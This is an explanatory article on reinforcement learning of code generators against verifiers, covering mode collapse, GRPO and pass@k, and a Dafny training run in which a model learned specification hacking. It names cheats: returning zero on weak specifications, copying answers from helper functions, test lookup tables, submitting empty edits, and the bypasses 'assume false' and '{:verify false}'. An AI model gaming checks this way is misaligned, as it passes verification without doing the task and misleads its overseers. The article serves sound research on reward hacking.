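# Mode collapse and reward hacking in code generators trained by reinforcement learning

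## What does it mean to train a code generator on a verifier's reward?

A code generator is a language model that writes programs from task descriptions. Its developers first train it to predict text, much of it source code, and then train it further using judgements of the programs it writes. When an automatic checker, or verifier, makes those judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier accepts or rejects each program, and training makes programs like the accepted ones more probable.

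This training can fail in two ways. In mode collapse, the model starts writing the same few programs. In reward hacking, it earns reward with programs that pass the verifier without doing the task. A model can do both at once, writing the same short program for many tasks and earning high reward while solving few of them.

To train a code generator on test results, the model writes a program, the trainer runs it on hidden test cases, and the program earns reward if it passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits CodeRL, a 2022 system, with introducing this practice and treats it as established. The name RLVR dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on post-training open language models. Until then, the reward had usually come from a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu team kept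 the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, at first for mathematics and for instructions with checkable conditions.

### A model as a distribution over programs

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt $x$, the model defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all programs $y$ it could write. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy, and they call a program sampled from it during training a rollout.

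Take a small task: return the largest number in a non-empty list `xs` of natural numbers. A policy might put 40% of its probability on programs that return `max(xs)`, 10% on programs that sort the list and return the last item, and the rest on loops, some of them with bugs. Training on a verifier's reward $r$ changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

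Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce one reference program, token by token. A verifier's reward depends only on the finished program, so the model can earn it with any program the verifier accepts. This suits programming, where many different programs do the same job. But the objective has no term for how the policy divides its probability among accepted programs. A policy that always writes `max(xs)` and one that samples evenly from twenty correct programs both have an expected reward of 1.

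### Two kinds of verifier

The most common verifier is a suite of unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the known answer. For the largest-number task, a suite might hold three tests, which expect 9 for `[9, 2, 5]`, 4 for `[4, 1]` and 7 for `[7]`. Passing all three shows only that a program is right on those inputs. A program that returns `xs[0]`, the first item, also passes, because the largest number comes first in every test. Such a program is a false positive, meaning that the verifier accepts it even though it does not do the intended task.

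Real test suites have gaps of this kind. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to these problems, and the models' success rates with 100 attempts per problem fell by as much as 28.9%. Newer suites have fewer gaps. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 model-written repairs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, but differed from the reference answer. It submitted them to the official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which runs a fuller hidden suite, and the judge rejected four, or 1.85%. The same paper cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 code-completion examples. These figures come from evaluation, where a wrong program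 that passes the tests makes one score inaccurate. In training, such a program does more harm because the reward makes the model more likely to write it again.

A proof checker works differently. The programmer writes a formal specification, a statement in logic of what the program must do, and the checker accepts the program only if it can establish that the statement holds for every permitted input. Dafny is a programming language with such a checker built in. A Dafny specification for the largest-number task might begin like this:

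```
method Largest(xs: seq<nat>) returns (r: nat)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> r >= xs[i]
```

The `requires` line limits the inputs to non-empty lists, and the `ensures` line sets the condition that the result be at least as large as every item. No program that returns `xs[0]` can pass, but one that returns the sum of the list can, since a sum of natural numbers is never smaller than any of them. The specification should also require the result to be an item of the list. Tan (2026), who trained a model on Dafny's verdicts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that acceptance guarantees that a program satisfies $\varphi_{\text{given}}$, the specification in the file, but not that $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ matches $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$. A proof checker thus removes the uncertainty about untested inputs,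 but the specification itself may still be wrong.

### One step of GRPO

Most training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO using a learned reward model to score rollouts, whereas RLVR uses the verifier. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second large network to predict the reward for a half-written answer. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt.

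A step begins with a prompt and a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy. The verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$, here 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The trainer then computes an advantage for each rollout,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and changes the parameters in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make rollout $i$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the model that way, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and the size of the advantage sets how far.

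Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The accepted program gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each rejected program gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token of the accepted program becomes somewhat more likely, including tokens that did not contribute to its success. The advantage would still be 1.73 if the accepted program were the one that returns `xs[0]`.

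An accepted rollout has a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are accepted. If it is the only one accepted in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.65. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits both this division and GRPO's averaging over the length of each output.

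If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every $r_i$ equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or skip the group.) The prompt teaches nothing in that step, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn this into an exact statement. With $k$ acceptances among $G$ rollouts, the update equals

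$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradient terms of the accepted and the rejected rollouts. The multiplier is 0.433 for one acceptance in four, 0.5 for two in four, and 0 for none or all.

Such silent groups are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With $G = 8$, this probability is below 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others.

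Two mechanisms usually limit how far training moves the policy. Clipping removes the gain from changing any token's probability by a large amount in a single step. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. They argue that it exists to keep the policy within the range where a learned reward model is still accurate, and that a rule-based verifier has no such limit. This argument is convincing for a checker that compares final answers in arithmetic, but less so for a test suite with few tests, which can also misjudge programs unlike any its author had in mind.

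### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that the verifier accepts a single sampled program, and pass@$k$ is the probability that it accepts at least one of $k$ samples. Pass@$k$ matters because a user with a test suite can sample many programs and keep one that passes. Codex, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with HumanEval, solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

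To estimate pass@k for a problem, one draws $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, and counts the number $m$ that the verifier accepts. The standard estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no accepted program. With the four rollouts above, $n = 4$ and $m = 1$. Three of the six possible pairs do not contain the accepted program, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Using the observed success rate of 0.25 to compute $1 - 0.75^2 \approx 0.44$ is simpler, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and tends to underestimate pass@k. For their estimates, they drew 200 samples per problem and averaged the results over problems.

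Varied samples improve pass@k up to a point. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. For one of their smaller models, 0.2 was best for pass@1, while 0.8, which gives more varied output, was best for pass@100. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compare two Olmo 3 models on HumanEval. The Think model led at pass@1, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but the Instruct model led at pass@16, by 98.2% to 95.7%. They attribute the reversal to the Think model's repeated solutions. Repetition hurts pass@k only on problems where the repeated program is wrong, because the extra samples are then wasted.

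Pass@k is a poor measure of variety, though. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that two models can have similar scores while one produces near-duplicates and the other covers many implementations. The score also counts every program that passes the verifier as a success, so `xs[0]` raises it as much as `max(xs)` does.

### Two failures and four cases

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines mode collapse as a policy concentrating its probability during training on a few high-reward responses, even though many others would earn about as much. The paper tracks this with entropy, $H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which falls towards zero as one response gains nearly all the probability. For programs, entropy over exact texts can be misleading, because four copies of one program with different variable names count as four outcomes. We therefore need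 a rule for which programs count as the same solution, and each class under that rule is a solution mode. Mode collapse then means that the policy concentrates on few solution modes or on near-identical outputs.

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, so a fall in variety is not enough to establish mode collapse. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring the distance between outputs over all samples and over correct ones only. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, they attributed 38% of the variety lost between the base and post-trained models to narrowing among correct answers. On HumanEval the share was less than 10%, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong programs.

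Definitions of reward hacking differ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, no proxy is safe from this unless it or the true reward is constant. The proof shows that reward hacking is possible, but not how often training leads to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter threshold, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. For example, a model might solve 10% of its tasks correctly before training, then afterwards solve 15% correctly and pass another 50% with incorrect code that the verifier accepts. Under this definition it has not hacked its reward, because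 it solves more tasks correctly than before.

For single programs, it is more useful to define reward hacking broadly, as earning reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, likewise treats it as a special case of the false positive, but reserves the term for a model that actively exploits a leak, such as by fetching the published fix from the internet. It is seldom possible to tell from the program alone whether the model did this. For example, `xs[0]` could be a mistake or a habit learned from training against the tests, and it earns the same reward either way.

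Mode collapse and reward hacking can each occur without the other, because the first concerns how the policy spreads its probability across programs and the second concerns what those programs do. The largest-number task and its three tests can illustrate all four combinations (both, either one alone, and neither), using four sampled programs for each.

| Case | The four programs | Accepted | Do the task |
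|---|---|---|---|
| Varied correct programs | `max(xs)`; sort and take the last item; a loop that keeps the largest item so far; a recursive comparison | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| One repeated correct program | `max(xs)`, four times | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Varied cheats | `xs[0]`; a table of the three test inputs and their answers; a table from the list's length to the answer; an object that reports itself equal to anything | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
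| One repeated cheat | `xs[0]`, four times | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The verifier's verdicts, pass@1 and pass@k are each the same across all rows. All the advantages are zero, so this prompt provides no training signal for GRPO to move the model out of any of the four states, including the bad ones.

People most fear the case where the generator repeats one cheat. Every copy gets a perfect score, further samples add nothing, and the rollouts contain no correct program for training to reinforce. Scores for single outputs cannot reveal the repetition because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes, collapse shows only in properties of the whole distribution, such as diversity. A diversity measure does detect the repetition, but it compares the programs only with one another, so it cannot distinguish four copies of the cheat `xs[0]` from four copies of the correct program `max(xs)`. Another test,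 on `[2, 9]`, can distinguish them because `xs[0]` returns 2 and `max(xs)` returns 9.

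## What happened when a model was rewarded by a proof checker?

A model trained against a proof checker cannot exploit missing tests, but it can still earn more reward without writing better programs. In an MIT thesis, Tan trained a small language model on the verdicts of Dafny's checker, and its average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read a sample of the programs behind the rise and found that some only returned zero.

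### How Dafny checks a program

Programmers call the conditions in Dafny's `requires` lines preconditions and those in its `ensures` lines postconditions. As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes, Dafny works out the weakest condition on the input under which the code will finish and satisfy its postconditions. It accepts the program if an automatic solver, usually Z3, proves that every input that meets the preconditions also meets this condition. The method works for serious software. Amazon Web Services used Dafny to rewrite and verify its authorisation engine, which runs a billion times a second.

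Loops need extra help. The solver cannot follow a loop through every possible number of passes, so the programmer supplies loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after each pass. A body for the largest-number task might look like this:

```
r := xs[0];
var i := 1;
while i < |xs|
  invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
  invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> r >= xs[j]
{
  if xs[i] > r { r := xs[i]; }
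  i := i + 1;
}
```

The second invariant means that `r` is at least as large as every item examined so far. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the list, so the invariant becomes the postcondition. Dafny rejects this correct loop if the invariants are missing. A model writing Dafny therefore has to produce both an algorithm and the key steps of its proof. A program that returns a constant needs neither, so returning a constant is by far the easiest way to earn the reward when the specification allows it.

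### The training run

Tan's tasks began as Python problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tan, used language models to turn these problems into Dafny specifications. ("Vericoding" is their word for writing verified code from a formal specification.) Tan chose Dafny for training because existing models handled it best. In the benchmark, 82% of the Dafny tasks were solved by at least one of the nine models tested, compared with 44% of the tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean.

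Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. The total, 883, is the same as the number of APPS tasks that Bursuc and colleagues generated before compilation, formatting and quality checks cut the set to 677, so Tan seems to have trained on the unchecked set. Each prompt contained an English description of the problem, the formal specification, any helper functions the specification used, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in.

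Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. It wrote eight programs per prompt, and Tan computed GRPO advantages within each group. Tan used no KL penalty, so only clipping limited how far the policy could move in a step. The run lasted 500 steps, or about 13 passes through the training tasks, and made an estimated 200,000 calls to the verifier.

A program earned 1.0 if it compiled and verified, and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. Everything else earned 0, including any program that failed a check for cheating. That check compared the program's `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals. It also looked for two well-known ways to bypass Dafny's verification: the statement `assume false`, from which the solver can prove anything, and the annotation `{:verify false}`, which exempts code from checking.

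GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when no program in a group verified, the 0.1 for a program that only builds had as much effect on training as the reward for a verified program would have had. Suppose one program in a group of eight builds but does not verify, and the other seven earn 0. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the program that builds gets an advantage of about 2.65. A program that verifies would get the same advantage if the other seven earned 0.

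| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.022 |
| Step 430 (best on validation) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

These numbers are average staged rewards, not pass rates. If a share $v$ of the programs verifies and a further share $b$ only builds, the average is $v + 0.1b$. An average of 0.581 means that $v$ is between 53.4% (if all the other programs build) and 58.1% (if none of them do). The starting average of 0.022 is possible even if no programs verified.

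Even the lower bound is surprisingly high for such a small model. In the tests by Bursuc and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.9% of the checked APPS tasks with five attempts at each, while Tan's model had one attempt. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to look at what Tan's model was writing. In the last 70 steps, the training reward also rose while the validation reward fell, which Tan interprets as overfitting.

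### What the model had learned to write

At each validation checkpoint, Tan logged the model's output for the same five validation prompts. One of them was a problem called Cowbell Packing, and the model's program for it verified:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
                                // the line above came with the task
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)  // so did this condition on the input
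  ensures result >= 0           // and this one, the only one on the answer
{
  result := 0;                  // the model wrote this
}
```

Dafny correctly accepted the program, because the specification requires a result that is not negative and the program returns zero. But the specification doesn't include anything about cowbells or how to pack them, so the program is a false positive for the intended task.

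The model could have done this without reinforcement learning. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful programs from models without this training and found trivial solutions wherever the specifications were weak. They call those solutions correct, which is fair because their models normally saw only the formal specification. Tan's model also had the English description in its prompt, so it had enough information to tell what the task was, but its reward did not depend on using that information.

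The second program comes from a problem called Farm-area. Leaving out the conditions on the input, it reads:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int  // came with the task
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }                            // the answer, as a formula

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)      // came with the task
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);             // the model wrote this
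}
```

Tan also counts this as specification hacking, meaning reward hacking that exploits a formal specification weaker or more revealing than intended. Returning zero gives a wrong answer to the cowbell problem, whereas calling the helper gives the right area for every farm, provided the formula is right, and a user who wanted the area would have no complaint. But Tan wanted the model to work out a solution and prove it, and the model instead learned to find the line that already contained one. This matters little for a task this small, since an honest solution would just repeat the same formula in the body. It matters more when the helper contains a real algorithm, and Tan also found tasks in which a predicate (a function that returns true or false) encoded the answer and the model only had to branch on it.

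The call was possible because Dafny lets executable code call ordinary functions. Executable code cannot call ghost functions, which exist only for the proof and are removed when the program compiles. According to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*, functions were ghost by default in 2013. Version 4 reversed the default, according to the Dafny project's FAQ, so a plain `function` is now executable unless the programmer marks it `ghost`. Bursuc and colleagues used ghost functions to reduce leakage but call this a partial remedy. Ghost functions block the call, but the model can still read the formula and copy it.

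Tan's third pattern is weaker. On some tasks the model settled on templates that built and never verified, and collected the 0.1.

### Why the checks for cheating did not catch it

Tan's checks look for tampering. Tan defines strict success as acceptance by the verifier plus two conditions: the program leaves the protected parts of the task unchanged, and it uses none of the forbidden constructs. The hack rate is then the share of accepted programs that are not strict successes,

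$$\text{HackRate} = \Pr[\text{not a strict success} \mid \text{accepted}].$$

A model that replaces `ensures sorted(a)` with `ensures true` raises this rate. The cowbell and farm programs do not, because both leave every clause unchanged and prove it without cheating. Both count as strict successes, and a model that wrote nothing else would have a hack rate of zero. The flaw was already in the tasks' original specifications, so comparing them with the submitted ones cannot reveal it.

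Holding out validation tasks did not help much either, because they came from the same translation process as the training tasks. A habit of returning zero or calling the helper could work on both.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic test for weak specifications, which allow more than one output for some permitted input. A strong specification allows exactly one output for every permitted input. To show weakness, the tool alters the original program until it finds a variant that still verifies, then searches for an input on which the two programs give different results. To show strength, it writes a small wrapper that calls the method twice on the same input and has Dafny try to prove the results equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the method's specification, not its body, so a successful proof covers every program that meets the specification.

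One of their examples closely resembles the cowbell program. The task is to count the rungs that someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but the specification requires only that the count not be negative. The tool replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and the new version passed verification. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

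The same test would rate the farm specification as strong, because its postcondition sets the result equal to a formula and so allows only one output. When a task's answer is a formula, the obvious way to strengthen the specification is to write that formula into it, so fixing a weak specification can leak the answer. Other tasks don't have this problem. A specification for sorting, for example, can require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, which determines the result without revealing how to sort.

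Weak specifications are common. Of the 3,910 verified methods that Silva and colleagues took from two Dafny benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. In one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the single-method files labelled "strong" had weak specifications. Some tasks have several right answers, and a good specification should then allow them all, so the 85% figure does not mean that a model could cheat on that share of tasks. Bursuc and colleagues reviewed specifications by hand in three languages, only for tasks that a model had solved, and judged roughly 9% too weak and another 15% poorly translated. Neither the 85% nor the 9% figure directly describes Tan's 883 tasks.

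Experts also write incomplete specifications. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

### Shrinking length and rising similarity

Tan also plotted two measures for the five logged prompts. The number of characters the model added to the given program fell quickly during training. The character-level similarity between each checkpoint's output and the final output for the same prompt rose early and approached one. Tan concludes that the model soon settled on short, repeated outputs, which would fit specification hacking better than real program synthesis.

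The plots are weaker evidence than the programs. They cover only five prompts, less than 2% of the validation set. The similarity curve also has to reach one at the end, because the last point compares the final output with itself. Only the early rise is informative. It shows that the model found something close to its final answer for these prompts and then stayed with it, which would also happen if it had found a correct program early.

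There was no control run, such as the same model trained on tasks with strong specifications, so it is unclear how much length and similarity would have changed without hacking. Some shortening is expected anyway, because a model that has learned a language tends to use fewer words in it. The similarity measure compares answers to the same prompt over time, and validation sampled only one program per prompt, so the measure does not establish mode collapse in the sense of one policy giving near-identical answers when it samples a prompt repeatedly.

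So the evidence for specification hacking comes from the programs that Tan read, which show convincingly that it happened and how. Nobody sorted all 265 validation outputs into honest and hacked ones, so hacking could account for a modest or a very large share of the 0.581.

### Filtering the tasks

To fix the problem, Tan removed the bad tasks, this time starting from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, how faithfully its specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution the specification leaked. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored well enough, allowing a little leakage, and used 919 for training and 230 for testing. The filter kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. This supports the suspicion that the first run used unusually poor tasks, although the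 filter also removed tasks for being too easy.

This kind of filter depends on the judgement of the model that applies it. *claimcheck* (2026) warns that a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards agreeing that the specification describes sorting. For example, a specification may require only that the output be in order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy. To reduce this bias, *claimcheck* has one model put the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and another compare that description with the request. Tan asked the model directly for scores, so some weak specifications may have passed the filter.

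Training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150, when the run ended. Training reward also fell over those last 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090, so this was not overfitting. The staged reward may again make the results look better than they are. A policy whose programs always build but never verify earns 0.1, so the final held-out reward of 0.097 is possible even if no programs verified. The model may have slid into writing code just to earn the 0.1, but other explanations are also possible.

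The filtered tasks were harder, came from more sources and required the model to answer in a structured format called JSON, so the gap between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure the amount of hacking in the first run.

Tan's explanation for the poor result is that the cleaner tasks gave GRPO too little to learn from. If the reward is simply 1 or 0 and each program verifies independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ is not silent, and so carries a signal, is

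$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one program verifies | Chance that a group of 8 carries a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

The curve is concave, so if tasks differ in difficulty, the average chance of a signal is at most the chance at the average $p$. This gives a rough estimate if training tasks are about as hard as held-out tasks. Before the first run, at most 2.2% of programs verified, so at most 16% of groups could have contained both a success and a failure. Before the filtered run, at most 0.3% of programs verified, so at most about one group in forty could have contained both.

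Weak specifications had been filling this gap. A model that can hardly write Dafny will still occasionally produce `result := 0`, so the tasks whose specifications accepted such answers were among the first to produce mixed groups, and the model learned from them. Removing those tasks made the reward more accurate but much rarer. The 0.1 reward for building was meant to help with this rarity, and it did provide an early signal, but only about whether the code compiled.

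In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed partial credit that follows the proof more closely. When Dafny rejects a program, it reports which proof obligations (the separate conditions the solver must establish) failed. Their reward is the weighted share of obligations the program meets, plus a large bonus if the whole program verifies. They fix the number of obligations for each task in advance so that the model cannot raise its reward by writing a program with easier ones.

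They compared this graded reward with a plain pass-or-fail reward, keeping all other settings the same. They used a 35-billion-parameter model and human-written Dafny programs with the bodies removed. The untrained model verified 66.1% of the held-out tasks. Pass-or-fail training raised this to 71.0%, and the graded reward raised it to 93.5%. Both trained systems had help from a second model that specialised in proofs. Without that help, the graded reward reached 88.7%. This is good evidence that sparse reward limits this kind of training and that partial credit can fix the problem.

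However, it does not help with weak specifications. Ma and colleagues also audit each program for cheating by checking that the specification is unchanged and that the program proves its obligations rather than assuming them. But `result := 0` would pass this audit on the cowbell task, meet every obligation and earn the full bonus.

### Four attempts with error messages

Tan's last run tackled the sparse signal by giving the model up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, the model saw the task again with its latest failed program and Dafny's error messages, but not its earlier failures. A program that verified on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned about 0.42. Tampering with the specification now brought a penalty of 0.5, whereas in the first run it had earned nothing.

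The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5% at the best checkpoint and 31.1% at the end. Tan compares the 31.1% with 9.7% from the filtered single-attempt run, but the 31.1% is a success rate and the 9.7% is a staged reward. On a common scale, Tan estimates that the last run would score between 0.33 and 0.38, still far above 0.097. The extra attempts may not explain the difference, because the last run also used a different model (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with 30 billion parameters), training system and reward. Tan makes the same point and calls the result evidence for the setup as a whole.

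The repair attempts seem to have contributed very little. In the logs of 320 validation episodes that Tan examined, 90 episodes ended in a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt and only three after a repair. The model first learned to answer in the right format, and JSON errors fell from about 70% of its turns to 1–2%. It then learned to write code that builds, and the share of turns that produced it rose from about 5% to 67%. Verification improved least, from 1–2% of turns to about 10%.

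The model made one of its few real repairs on a version of the largest-number task. Its loop was nearly right, but the invariant was too weak for Dafny to prove the postcondition. On the fourth attempt, the model split the invariant into two facts, that the current maximum occurs in the part of the array already searched and that nothing in that part exceeds it. Dafny then verified the program.

Far more often, the model submitted an empty or nearly empty edit after a failed attempt. Of the 558 episodes in the training logs that began with a failed attempt, 293 (52.5%) later included such an edit. On the FindCommonType task, the model first wrote a substantial loop with an invariant that Dafny could not prove. Its second attempt was a pair of empty braces, and its third and fourth were blank. The reward did little to discourage this, because an empty body that builds gets the same 0.1 as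 a serious program that is nearly proved.

Outputs shrank in this run too, from about 220 tokens per turn to between 125 and 130. In the first run, Tan took shrinking programs as a sign of specification hacking. In this run, where verification was improving, Tan describes the shorter answers as more concise. Both readings may be right, but average length alone cannot support either, since short correct programs and blank edits both lower it.

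## Why does training concentrate on a few correct programs?

Weak specifications explain why some of Tan's short programs earned reward, but not why the model settled on them so early and stopped trying others. Policies narrow to a few programs even when every accepted program is correct. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) look for the cause in the training process, since the reward is the same for every correct program.

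### The feedback loop

Training can only reinforce programs that the policy samples, and it reinforces a correct program each time the policy samples it. Suppose that, for the largest-number task, a policy writes `max(xs)` with probability 0.30, sorts the list and takes the last item with probability 0.20, and writes something wrong half the time. A large batch then contains about three copies of `max(xs)` for every two sorting programs. Every correct program earns the same reward, so `max(xs)` gets more reinforcement in total.

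To work out what this does over time, we can replace the language model with a table that holds one score $z_i$ for each program. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the expected reward $V$ follows from those:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad V = \sum_j p_j r_j.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $V$ is the pass rate. Raising one score changes the pass rate by $\partial V/\partial z_i = p_i(r_i - V)$. Under exact gradient flow, which means unlimited samples and infinitely small steps, each score changes at this rate. The logarithm of $p_1/p_2$ equals $z_1 - z_2$, so

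$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1(r_1 - V) - p_2(r_2 - V).$$

This is the central theorem of Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. If both programs are correct, both rewards are 1 and the equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - V).$$

In the example, the pass rate $V$ is 0.50. The score of `max(xs)` rises at a rate of $0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.15$ and the score of the sorting program at $0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.10$, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities grows at 0.05. As the ratio grows, it widens the gap $p_1 - p_2$, which speeds up the growth. But $V$ is rising too, and the factor $1 - V$ shrinks towards zero as $V$ nears 1, which slows the growth.

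The flow also keeps $e^{-z_2} - e^{-z_1}$ constant, which makes it possible to calculate the probabilities at any pass rate (treating all wrong programs as one outcome):

| Pass rate | `max(xs)` | Sorting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.50 |
| 90% | 62.3% | 27.7% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 81.9% | 17.1% | 4.79 |
| 99.9% | 92.7% | 7.2% | 12.8 |

At first both programs gain share from the wrong ones. Later `max(xs)` also gains share from the sorting program. The ratio never stops growing, but its growth keeps slowing. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes almost nine times as long as going from 90% to 99%.

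Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. For two correct programs with unequal starting probabilities, the first claim holds in the limit of endless training. The second does not hold, because exponential growth would require the right-hand side of the equation to stay above some fixed positive number. Instead, it falls to zero as the pass rate rises, so a policy that already passes every time does not change.

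Their claim that the result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm is too strong. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider an ideal update that picks the best new distribution within a limited distance of the current one. This update multiplies the probability of every accepted program by the same factor. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 might become 0.36 and 0.24, which keeps their ratio at 1.5. So the loop comes from following the gradient of the scores, which raises each accepted program's score in proportion to its probability.

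### Why real training can collapse faster

Real training runs differ from exact gradient flow in several ways, and most of them strengthen the concentration. For example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in a large group changes the advantage of an accepted program from $1 - V$ to $\sqrt{(1-V)/V}$. At a pass rate of 99%, that is about 0.10 instead of 0.01, so learning slows down much later. For a single prompt, the policy still passes through the probabilities in the table, but sooner. The last row now takes less than three times as long as the one before it.

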